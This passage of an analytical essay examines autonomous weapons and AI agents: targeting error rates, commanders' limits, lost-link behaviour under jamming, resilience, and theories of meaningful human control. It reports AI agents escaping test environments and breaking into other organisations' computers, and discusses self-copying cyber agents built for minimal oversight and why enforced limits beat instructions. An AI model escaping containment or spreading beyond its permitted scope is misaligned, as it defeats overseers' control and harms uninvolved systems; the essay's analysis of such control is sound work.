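Slightly more than half of the flagged vehicles are therefore ones that people had forbidden the weapon to attack. The rule was clear, and the software applied it to the vehicles as it had classified them. But forbidden vehicles are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong identifications than correct ones.

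Drawing the area more tightly greatly reduces misidentifications. If the commander can draw the boundary around the same 10 targets and only 90 other vehicles, the classifier still flags 9.5 vehicles correctly on average but only 0.9 wrongly. About 91 percent of its identifications are then right, with no improvement to the software. In the original area, a limit of two engagements leaves the error rate unchanged but reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from 9.9 to about one.

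The 1 percent error rate was an average over many kinds of vehicle, and it may be too low for tractors, which look and sound more like tanks than cars do. If 40 tractors then enter the smaller area and the classifier mistakes 20 percent of them for tanks, it adds 8 wrong identifications, compared with 0.4 at the average rate.

Wood recommends requiring several sensors to agree. If two sensors each had the error rates above and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 9 permitted targets and 0.1 forbidden vehicles. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A bulldozer, for example, is heavy, loud and made of metal, so radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors may all misidentify it. If both sensors always made the same mistakes, the second would not remove any of the 9.9 wrong identifications. A camera might help more because it measures something different,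 but only when fog or smoke doesn't hide the vehicle.

A high confidence threshold is also an incomplete safeguard. Devitt imagines a ground robot that identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels. The figure measures only how well the object fits what the software learned in training.

### Wood's argument for control without supervision

Wood argues that limits fixed in advance are a form of control even when nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, instead wants people to "exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood replies that this would rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It might also rule out ordinary munitions that release several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each warhead will strike.

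Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the machine carries them out. Wood holds that people need to be only in the policy loop, but that they must understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and restrict its use accordingly. A commander whose weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers might keep it away from building sites or use it only at night.

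Wood argues that a mistake need not mean a loss of control, using the example of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. If the grenade kills civilians, the soldier still controlled it, because people control what they set in motion but never fully control the outcome. By the same reasoning, the commander would still have controlled the drone in the valley if it hit a tractor.

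This is persuasive as an account of responsibility. The commander chose the weapon, the place and the hour, and cannot blame the drone. But the families could all die while the drone remained under control. Wood even says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. People who demand control over weapons usually want it to make wrongful deaths less likely, and control in this sense might not do that.

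The grenade also explodes within seconds, so the soldier's knowledge is almost up to date. Wood accepts that longer times and distances call for more precautions, but denies that they by themselves undermine control. Yet a commander's forecast becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies. At the rate of arrivals assumed above, civilians would almost certainly enter the valley within a day. For a long enough mission, nobody could meet Wood's requirement of reasonable foresight without further precautions. Wood's argument works best for short missions in small areas that people know well.

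Wood's argument also assumes that states try to obey the law, and it excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Wood says the argument answers one objection to autonomous weapons and is not necessarily an argument for using them.

### Will-extending and will-offloading systems

The most original part of Wood's paper compares such weapons with software that only gives advice. A will-extending system carries out what a person has already decided. The drone is will-extending if its commander has decided to destroy every tank in the valley and understands how the drone will do it. A will-offloading system leads people to hand over the decision itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an officer who has come to trust it more than their own judgement. The officer approves every strike but, according to Wood, does not meaningfully control anything.

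This reverses the usual ranking, in which a person in the loop has more control than a person off it. Wood considers the objection that the two cases are alike, because a senior officer also sets the criteria for the recommendation software. Wood replies that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must think through the engagement beforehand, whereas a user of the software sees its recommendation first, and this can shape all their later thinking.

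That is a real difference, but the commander may not do the thinking. A tired staff can copy yesterday's search area and target list into today's order. They can also ask recommendation software where to send the drone, and so offload the decision before launching a weapon that supposedly extends their will. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether advisory software strengthens or weakens a person's judgement. The same is true of weapons, so the distinction is more useful for judging how people work with a machine than for classifying it.

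### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an advance control directive, a document that would require commanders to do this thinking. It would state what a system may do while people cannot intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

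Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulations, they could slow down a cyber defence that acts faster than people can follow, and speed up a long undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can handle, its permitted missions, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for which functions and what the machine must record for later review.

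Medical directives carry more legal weight if patients have had good, sustained conversations with experts. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. A signature would not be enough, because commanders cannot take full responsibility for a plan if someone has withheld relevant facts from them.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Care directives have helped some patients, but plenty of evidence shows that they often do not affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly near the end of life, and patients cannot discuss every combination of circumstances in advance. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, because people can restrict what machines do and the machines will not change their minds about the agreement.

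However, the main difficulty in medicine was that circumstances changed, and a machine that sticks to its instructions does not solve this. The drone in the valley also has nobody to interpret its instructions when something unexpected happens, whereas a patient usually has a doctor or relative who can interpret the directive.

A well-written directive could still protect the families. Devitt wants machines to compare what they sense with the baseline information in the directive. Since the scouts counted 12 vehicles, the directive could require the drone to leave if it counts more than 20. The drone would only have to detect that the valley no longer matched the plan, without recognising a family or even a tractor.

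Such a rule would also end the mission if nine more tanks arrived, and an enemy who guessed the rule could protect the tanks by parking trucks beside them. Commanders would have to decide whether the added safety was worth those lost opportunities. A directive that made them decide before launch would be better than a general instruction to take care.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux is more concerned with the organisation around a document than with the document itself. The 2023 US directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, but in Deveraux's view it does not specify what commanders must do before launching an autonomous weapon. Deveraux would build the missing rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

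To be certified, the people who plan and launch these missions must pass a dedicated course with realistic simulations. A certified planner should know that the drone may confuse tractors with tanks, and might ask which way the villagers would flee.

Rules on authority would determine who may release each weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. Deveraux argues that a trained staff satisfies the requirement for human judgement by properly planning a lawful attack. Reserving every decision for the highest officials would make the weapons too slow to use in ordinary combat.

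The restrictions are the only pillar that still constrains the drone once it is in the air. Deveraux would have the department forbid certain uses rather than permit only a short list of easily recognised targets. Such a list would make the weapons less useful. The two approaches differ when the drone meets something unfamiliar. A drone that may attack only what it positively identifies as a tank should leave an unrecognised tractor alone, but one that may attack any armoured-looking vehicle not on a forbidden list may fire. Commanders could add their own list of permitted targets, and for this mission they should.

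For accountability after the attack, Deveraux wants investigators with technical expertise and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the US military uses for aviation safety. An investigation would not save the families, but it could lead other units to change their abort conditions. It need not end in punishment, since the cause may be a design fault or poor intelligence.

Deveraux says that a person is always in the loop if the loop includes design, planning and launch. This is true, but defining the loop this broadly makes the phrase much less useful, because it would apply equally to a drone that nobody can reach and to one that an operator can recall, even though a recall could save families' lives.

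### Boundaries for software agents

A geographic boundary does little to limit a program that moves between computers. The US Army is nevertheless interested in attacking with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, The Intercept, October 2026) reports on leaked documents about a project called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would find their own way through an enemy's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there.

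Citing public records, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks. The organisers chose one company's bid on 8 October and planned a prototype for around 23 November. In an example from their slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer.

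When agents can copy themselves, it is important to limit their number. If the original and every copy each made three more copies an hour, there would be 4,096 agents after six hours. A central count would not work if the agents could not communicate. Designers could instead limit the number of generations, because each agent would need to store only its own generation number. If the original makes three copies, each of those makes three more, and copying then stops, there are never more than 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents.

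Other limits also have software counterparts. An agent can have an expiry date, or check for a particular program before it attacks. A geographic boundary is much harder to replace. The closest equivalent is a list of permitted network addresses, but people cannot tell from an address who depends on the computer behind it. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, quotes the security executive Hyrum Anderson, who asks whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy is running its operation from there, and disable the utility too.

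A better boundary would list the systems whose owners and uses people have checked, and set permissions for each kind of action. The agent might be allowed to read data on an intermediate computer but not to change or delete anything. People would then be limiting how the agent reaches its target as well as which targets it can reach.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was programmed to attack only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and to stop spreading in June 2012. These limits did not confine it to its target, and by September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec. The target check prevented it from sabotaging most of these machines, but their owners still had to remove it.

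### Instructions and enforced limits

According to Bot Mutiny, the Army would give ECHOTRIBBLE's agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where they attack. These triggers offer more protection if they are enforced limits rather than instructions, because an agent told not to leave a network may misunderstand the instruction or pursue its goal regardless. An enforced limit, such as a firewall that blocks the connection, makes leaving impossible or at least difficult. Like a run-time monitor on a drone, the firewall works whatever the agent's reasons for trying to leave.

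The Army wants enforced limits for Project Griffin, which would use AI agents to defend Army networks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that the agents would act through separate security programs such as Microsoft Defender. Administrators would set how confident the system must be before it takes each level of action. They would also have a switch to stop pending actions within seconds, an undo function and a complete record of what the agents did.

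Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that a human was in the loop for all of its AI agents' work, and a governance board decides which tasks the agents may perform unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank also said that no agent had yet strayed and that the command would gradually reduce the guardrails, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These agents had narrow roles in a test environment and on the Army's own network, so their record is weak evidence about agents that attack other networks.

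Enforced limits can fail too. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments, which are supposed to be enforced limits, and broken into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny relays Biddle's point that nobody had told the agents to attack anything. A test environment fails if it has a gap, and an agent built to find weaknesses in computer security is unusually likely to find one.

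Limits are also harder to enforce on an enemy's network than on the Army's own. If the AI model runs on an Army server and sends out its commands, a separate program can check each command before it leaves. An agent inside an air-gapped system has to bring the checking program with it and run it on a computer that the agent may fully control. Nobody could order the agent to stop, either, because it would have no outside connection.

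## Resilience under jamming, damage and attack

An enemy can cut a drone off from its operators by jamming its radio, which means drowning out the signal with noise. The drone's usefulness then depends on its resilience, the ability to keep or recover useful performance after jamming, damage, cyberattack or surprise. Resilience is an advantage in most machines, but in a weapon it can also allow an attack to continue when nobody can call it off.

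### Ways of surviving a disruption

A drone is robust if a disruption does not affect its work, such as when it takes sharp photographs despite a strong gust. It has redundancy if it carries a spare, such as a second radio. It degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually, for example by sending still pictures when the link can no longer carry video. It recovers if it regains lost performance, perhaps by finding a frequency that the enemy is not jamming.

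*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* describes a 2026 design for a drone that works with a ground vehicle. The drone is designed to degrade gracefully when communication is lost. During short gaps, the software predicts the carrier vehicle's movement. If a gap lasts too long, it aborts the manoeuvre, so the mission fails but the drone stays stable. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants whole military organisations to degrade gracefully too, instead of collapsing. It counts people and procedures as part of the system, so a crew that can still navigate by paper map adds to resilience.

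*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) compares three plans for surveying a dangerous area with a fleet of drones. The drones can communicate only at their base, and the mission succeeds only if images of every part of the area reach it. With three drones, the plans work as follows.

The efficient plan gives each drone a different part of the area, so all three must return. One has to visit a particularly dangerous spot and gets back only 73 percent of the time. The chance of success is

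0.733 × 0.961 × 0.971 ≈ 68 percent

The robust plan sends every drone over the whole area by a different route. Each returns only about 71 percent of the time, but one is enough:

1 − 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 98 percent

The resilient plan divides the area as the efficient plan does, then sends surviving drones back out to cover whatever the lost ones missed. It also succeeded about 98 percent of the time in simulation. On ten altered maps, with fleets of five or six drones, it lost between 0.7 and 0.8 drones on average, compared with between 1.8 and 2.7 for the robust plan.

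The resilient plan would do worse in war than in the simulation, which assumes that drones can set off again without delay and that the enemy does not learn their routes. The figures also leave out an advantage of the plan, which is that the fleet recovers at the base, where people can look at what happened and decide whether to send anything back. They cannot do this when a drone repairs its own plan in the air.

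### The self-management loop

IBM proposed a control loop for autonomic computing that repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), all using a shared store of knowledge. Suppose one motor on a six-rotor survey drone starts to lose thrust.

1. Monitor: the software records how the drone responds to gusts and how much thrust each motor delivers.
2. Analyse: the drone is taking longer than usual to steady itself, and one motor delivers less thrust than the software ordered. The likeliest cause is a fault in that motor's controller.
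3. Plan: the drone could land, fly home slowly or restart the controller. A restart takes two seconds, and five rotors can hold the drone up for that long, so the software chooses the restart.
4. Execute: the software restarts the controller and checks that full thrust has returned.

The knowledge store holds a description of healthy flight, the available remedies and the rules for when to use them. After the software tries a remedy, the store also holds the result, so the software can try something else if the fault returns.

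The first two steps can reveal damage that a person watching the drone would miss. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) reports simulations of a four-rotor drone with weakened rotors. The drone could hover even with severe damage, but at an 80 percent loss of effectiveness it lost control every time it tried to fly a figure of eight. A system close to instability takes longer to settle after a small disturbance, and this warning sign was measurable while the drone was still hovering.

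*Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, TNO, 2025) applies the loop to cyberattacks. Ali and Fransen define autonomous cyber resilience as a system's ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and accidental disruptions, and so achieve its objectives, without direct human control. They leave people out because attacks increasingly happen at machine speed, while most responses do not.

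Ali and Fransen start from an existing catalogue of defensive techniques and work out what each would need to run by itself. For redundancy, the software has to track how heavily each resource is loaded, select a spare, switch over to it and learn from the result. To protect the system's integrity, it has to compare the current state with a trusted baseline, isolate any corrupted component and update the baseline. Robust design, encryption and access control remain necessary, but they are not part of the autonomic control loop.

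Ali and Fransen reviewed 54 systems from engineering journals, all called autonomous by their makers, for awareness, decision-making, action and the ability to adapt. All had some awareness, but by their count only 46 percent had all four abilities. The sample included a camera system for monitoring dairy cows, so the figure is weak evidence about weapons. More usefully, they found that adaptation was often missing where safety mattered most, as in self-driving cars, because a machine that keeps learning may become dangerous. A weapon that cannot adapt could be safer for the same reason, though less resilient.

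The guidelines are an early framework, and Ali and Fransen doubt that they chose the best catalogue to build on. They point out that the self-repairing part must itself be resilient. An attacker who altered the trusted baseline could make the loop shut down healthy components. Even without an attacker, the loop could mistake a commander's unusual order for an intrusion and block it. Letting the loop decide which commands are genuine can therefore reduce the operator's control, whereas letting it restart a motor controller does not.

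### Why jamming leads to onboard autonomy

A pilot who steers a small attack drone by video needs a working radio link until impact. Longer-range drones usually need satellite signals to determine their position. Electronic warfare units interfere with both.

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones. Its commander compares jamming to playing a second rapper at the same speed as the first, so that nobody can make out the words. The unit also spoofs drones, which means posing as the operator and sending false commands. For a time it could order a drone to reconnect to its controller, and the drone would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall.

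One response to jamming is to let the drone finish an attack itself. Defense One (2026) describes a Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, that can take over once a person has selected the target. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, reports that AI targeting spread widely among short-range drones from 2025 and reached medium-range ones in 2026. In August 2026, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал that drones were increasingly completing their missions after jamming cut them off.

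The military benefit appears to be large. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation made strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives the underlying figures as a rise from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army needs almost seven drones for each hit at 15 percent, but fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. The figures would overstate the software's effect if the best crews received it first, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to adopt it.

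These drones are mostly not autonomous weapons under the US definition, because a person still selects the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people still flew them by hand until the last stretch and that full autonomy was hardly desirable from a military standpoint. But if a bus pulls up beside the target after the link has failed, the pilot cannot see it or turn the drone away, and so has lost control even though the drone's legal category has not changed.

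Operators can keep control of some drones until impact despite jamming, because these drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, leaving the enemy no radio signal to jam. The length of the cable limits the drone's range. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The pressure towards autonomy is therefore greatest for weapons that fly too far to be controlled by cable. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran attack drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

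### Small models on board and large models elsewhere

A drone needs a more capable model to interpret an unfamiliar scene than to follow a vehicle for the last few hundred metres, and such models need more computing power than a small drone can carry. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines this trade-off.

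A small model can run on the drone itself. It responds quickly and needs no link, but it cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. A large model can consider more of the context, but it is too slow for many tasks and usually has to run on computers elsewhere, which leaves the drone dependent on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches and to put the more capable models on a few large, expensive aircraft first.

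GovAI estimates that, if current trends hold, models as capable as today's best will not fit within the memory and power limits of most drones for at least one to three years. They would also have to become faster and more reliable to be useful in combat. GovAI finds that general-purpose AI still cannot match human drone operators, and it advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots while preparing for rapid progress.

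The worst feature of a remote model for human control is that it may share a link with the operator, so one jammer can cut off both. The drone then has to fall back on its small, less capable onboard model just when nobody can supervise it. Putting a better model on board would reduce mistakes, but the operator still could not correct the rest.

### A resilient mission without human control

Suppose that an armed drone spends 40 minutes searching a road for rocket launchers, which it may attack. Its performance is the amount of road it searches per minute, as a percentage of what it can manage at its best. After 10 minutes the enemy jams its link and its satellite navigation. The drone drops to 40 percent for 10 minutes while it works out its position from landmarks. It then searches at 80 percent for the remaining 20 minutes. Its average performance is

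(10 × 100 + 10 × 40 + 20 × 80) ÷ 40 = 75 percent

The operators could stop it only during the first 10 minutes:

10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent

The drone kept three quarters of its performance under heavy jamming, which many commanders would call an excellent result. But for three quarters of the mission, nobody could have stopped it from attacking.

Average performance is a common measure of resilience, but it leaves out the lowest point, here 40 percent, and the time the drone took to improve, here 10 minutes. Engineers can report these too, but none of these three figures shows whether anyone was in control. If the link had come back after 20 minutes and the drone had flown exactly the same search, all three would be unchanged, but the operators could have stopped it for 75 percent of the mission. A test report should therefore also give the number of minutes in which the weapon could attack and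 nobody could stop it, which is 30 in the original example.

Designers can reduce that number by making the link more resilient. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) defines a resilient link as one that sustains a minimum level of service, adapts to changing conditions and restores communication after an interruption. For a weapon, the minimum could be the ability to receive a stop order, which takes far less data than live video. Operators who had lost the video could then still call off the drone if soldiers on the ground reported refugees on the road.

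Spoofing complicates even a stop order, because a drone that obeys every stop order it receives will also obey fake ones sent by the enemy. Designers can make the drone check more carefully who sent the order, but the stricter the check, the more likely it is to reject a genuine order when interference has damaged part of the message. Whoever decides how strict the check should be has to weigh missions lost to fake stop orders against attacks that go ahead because the drone rejected a real one.

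### What a weapon should do when its link fails

Designers or commanders have to choose what a machine does when it can no longer communicate with its operators, known as its lost-link behaviour. The table shows four options applied to the 40-minute search.

| Lost-link behaviour | Average performance | Cost to the mission | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 25 percent | The enemy can end the search by jamming | Low if the drone cannot fire on the way back |
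| Loiter and wait | 75 percent if the link returns after 10 minutes, 25 percent if it never does | The drone uses up fuel, and the enemy can keep it waiting | Low while it holds fire, though it may crash if it waits too long |
| Disarm and keep searching | 75 percent for the search, but no attacks after the first 10 minutes | Launchers that it finds may escape | Low, apart from a crash or an unexploded warhead |
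| Continue within limits | 75 percent | Small | Highest, because it can attack for 30 minutes without supervision |

Loitering matches the 75 percent achieved by carrying on alone if the link returns after 10 minutes, because the drone still searches at full performance for 30 of the 40 minutes. But the enemy decides when the jamming stops. Laichter and Moroziuk describe a Ukrainian unit that exploits Russian drones that turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

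Continuing within limits avoids that problem, but the limits may already be out of date. If civilians arrive as often as in the valley example, the chance that some will come down the road during the 30 unsupervised minutes is about 10 percent. Jamming satellite navigation can also make a boundary less reliable, because a boundary works only if the drone can determine its position. A time limit is safer in this respect because it needs only a working clock.

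How recently a person saw the target also matters. If the link fails 5 seconds before impact, the operator's decision is still nearly current, and swerving away could put the drone into a house. After 20 minutes without contact, the decision may no longer fit what is on the road. A sensible rule could let a drone finish an attack only within a short time of its last contact with the operator.

Recent attacks on Kyiv show what can happen when an attacker accepts much looser limits. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia's Shahed drones normally keep looking for a target until their fuel runs out if they lose remote guidance. Russia reportedly changed this procedure on 2 December 2026. With Ukraine jamming both satellite navigation and radio control, the drones relied on their own guidance and struck "anywhere", according to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack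 Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The city's mayor said the attack killed nine people and injured 47.

Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, and scattered damage would also fit a deliberate attack on the city. But if the explanation is right, jamming protected the intended targets and moved the danger to other people. Those who sent armed drones with that setting over a city are still responsible.

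For a drone that searches for targets, disarming is usually the best choice. The drone continues to fly and collect images but leaves the attack to someone who has a link. Missile defence is again the exception, because continuing is easier to justify there, especially on a ship at sea with few civilians nearby.

An unarmed machine can also endanger people by stopping. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that a remotely controlled evacuation vehicle that loses its link may leave a wounded soldier in the line of fire. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a fictional case of the same problem. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the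 track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message fails to get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative officers expect of good subordinates, who know the purpose of an order and can depart from its details. It is hard to disagree here, since the alternative was to leave the soldier in front of a tree. But the decision is easy because the vehicle has no weapon, the breach is small, and the commander would obviously have approved. A drone that treated its permitted area as flexibly could attack a village because the launchers had moved there, and later approval would not undo the harm. Commanders would need to specify which limits a machine may relax when it is cut off, such as travel time, and which it must always keep, such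 as whom it may attack.

### Whether automation has weakened military resilience

In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, written in late 2023, former US naval officer Hagerott argues that armed forces have already gone too far. Hagerott blames a doctrine from the 1970s and 1980s that prized making decisions faster than the enemy. The doctrine made sense for fighter pilots who were not connected to a network, but applying it everywhere filled the forces with digital devices that an enemy can hack.

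The core of the argument is about how failures spread. A traitor in a cockpit can misuse one aircraft, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect every aircraft that runs it. The survey drones illustrate why this matters. Under the robust plan, three drones succeed about 98 percent of the time, but only because their failures are independent. If there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy has found a flaw that disables all of them, success falls to

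0.9 × 0.976 ≈ 88 percent

Extra drones with the same software can never raise it above 90 percent.

Like Hawley, Hagerott warns that people lose skills when machines do the work. The crew of the minesweeper USS Guardian relied too heavily on satellite positions and digital charts, did not check them by eye, and ran the ship aground. Skilled people can notice that equipment is failing, while a hacked device may keep reporting that all is well. Hagerott therefore wants crews to practise navigating and communicating without computers, and wants ships to have what sailors called a "Get-Home Box", a simple bypass that lets the crew steer and move the ship when advanced electronics fail.

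Hagerott accepts that missile defence needs automation, having served on a ship with the automated Aegis system. Once, when the computer acted by itself, Hagerott could turn a mechanical key that cut the firing signal. The key was simple, worked without the computer, and was within reach of someone who understood what was happening.

Goncharuk takes the opposite view, that current systems are brittle because they still need satellites, data links and pilots, all of which an enemy can attack. Ukraine does not have enough drone pilots, and training one to a basic level takes at least three months. A machine that can perceive and act by itself would keep working when the connections fail. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous navigation, so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the Ukrainian evidence on jamming supports it.

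Hagerott and Goncharuk disagree less than they seem to, because jamming and hacking are different threats. Onboard autonomy helps against jamming, since the machine no longer needs the signal. It helps much less against a flaw in the onboard software, and may make things worse by adding more software to attack. Both distrust machines that depend on a network, but Hagerott would rely instead on human skill where possible, and Goncharuk on software.

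However, Goncharuk asks for more than jamming can justify in saying that, within five years, military systems should be able to determine their own missions. An example is a submersible that notices an enemy ship and chooses to shadow it. A vehicle that has lost its link needs to find its way and avoid obstacles, not choose a new mission.

Hagerott's remedy, by contrast, needs sailors aboard to use the key and the Get-Home Box, so it wouldn't work on an uncrewed ship. Designers of an uncrewed ship could add a simple backup, separate from the main software, that can only disarm the weapons and steer for home. That would protect civilians if the main software failed, but an enemy who learned how to trigger the backup could send the whole fleet home.

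## Meaningful human control and what autonomics adds to it

Even when a weapon obeys every stop order, stays inside its limits and keeps working under jamming, it may still be unclear who is responsible for the deaths it causes. Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss this problem as a question of meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force. They disagree about how much is enough. Philosophers have proposed conditions that engineers can compare with what autonomics offers. Some critics want to drop the phrase.

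### From a campaign to a theory

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. Roff and Moyes (2016) explained the idea to diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the widely shared premises that no machine should apply force without any human control, and that merely pressing a button when a computer prompts it does not count as control. Neither premise settles how much control is enough. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the requirement together.

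Roff and Moyes's own list of what control needs begins with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the machine and its surroundings. Somebody must act while that information is still current, and somebody must be accountable. Engineers can work on much of this list, but Roff and Moyes point out that good technology cannot ensure control by itself, because a machine is predictable only in circumstances that people understand. They are also more permissive about intervention than the campaign's phrase suggests, and accept that another machine may step in where people are too slow.

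*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) attributes the appeal of the phrase "meaningful human control" among governments partly to its being easy to understand and vague enough for opponents to share. The phrase also let diplomats discuss how much control people should have instead of arguing about what autonomy is. Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 the United Nations expert group had moved on to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

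Meanwhile, researchers had applied the older phrase, "meaningful human control", to self-driving cars, surgical robots and diagnostic software. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of work on health care, found no consistent set of conditions for such control. Two conditions that came up often were "tracing", in 17 publications, and "tracking", in 12. Both come from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted to give engineers a theory they could use in design.

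### Tracking: responding to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with the question of when people are responsible for their actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the action must come from the person's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding must respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise a good reason to go out, but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act, so the same tests apply to the people and the weapon together.

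Tracking is their version of responding to reasons. A system tracks if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the facts, they borrow conditions from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer relies on a drone's software to find out whether children are near a target. The software tracks this fact if both of the following are true:

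- If children were there, the software would report them.
- If children were not there, the software would not report them.

The conditions also cover what the software would do in different circumstances, so correct results today are not enough to meet them. In one example, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and makes no mistakes. But it has only learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

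Such a program can score well despite its fault. In a hypothetical test, 95 of 100 wolves stand on snow and 95 of 100 huskies stand on grass, so a program that only detects snow gets 95 percent of the animals right. After snow covers the grass, the same program labels all 200 animals wolves and gets 50 percent right. The first score never measured its ability to recognise a wolf.

A weapon could detect every child perfectly and fire anyway. It would then track the children's presence but not the commander's reason for holding back. The full condition requires the weapon's behaviour to change both when morally relevant facts change and when the commander's reasons change.

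This differs from what engineers usually mean by control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic control theory is about how a controller causally affects a machine, whereas tracking is about how well the machine's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons and goals. The cart on a straight track was controllable in the engineering sense because the right pushes could take it anywhere. It would satisfy the tracking condition if it went where people had reason to want it, even with nobody pushing. Having someone at the controls is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control of a weapon.

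The theory does not specify whose reasons count, which could be those of a commander, a designer or a legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that both of their conditions hold when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what the commander wants. This is sensible in one respect, since the commander's control makes the commander guilty. But it also means that a weapon can count as tracking the "relevant" reasons while responding to none that the law recognises. Engineers therefore need somebody else to tell them which reasons a weapon should track before they can design it to do so.

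Even then, the reasons may not point to a single action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory has paid little attention to such cases and that they are a problem for both of its conditions. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, for example, the driverless evacuation vehicle offers the commander three routes before it sets off with the wounded soldier. Open ground is the fastest way to surgery, but the enemy would probably see the vehicle and might fire on the rest of the unit. A track under trees is better hidden but may be blocked. A steep, well-concealed path is slow and could drain the battery.

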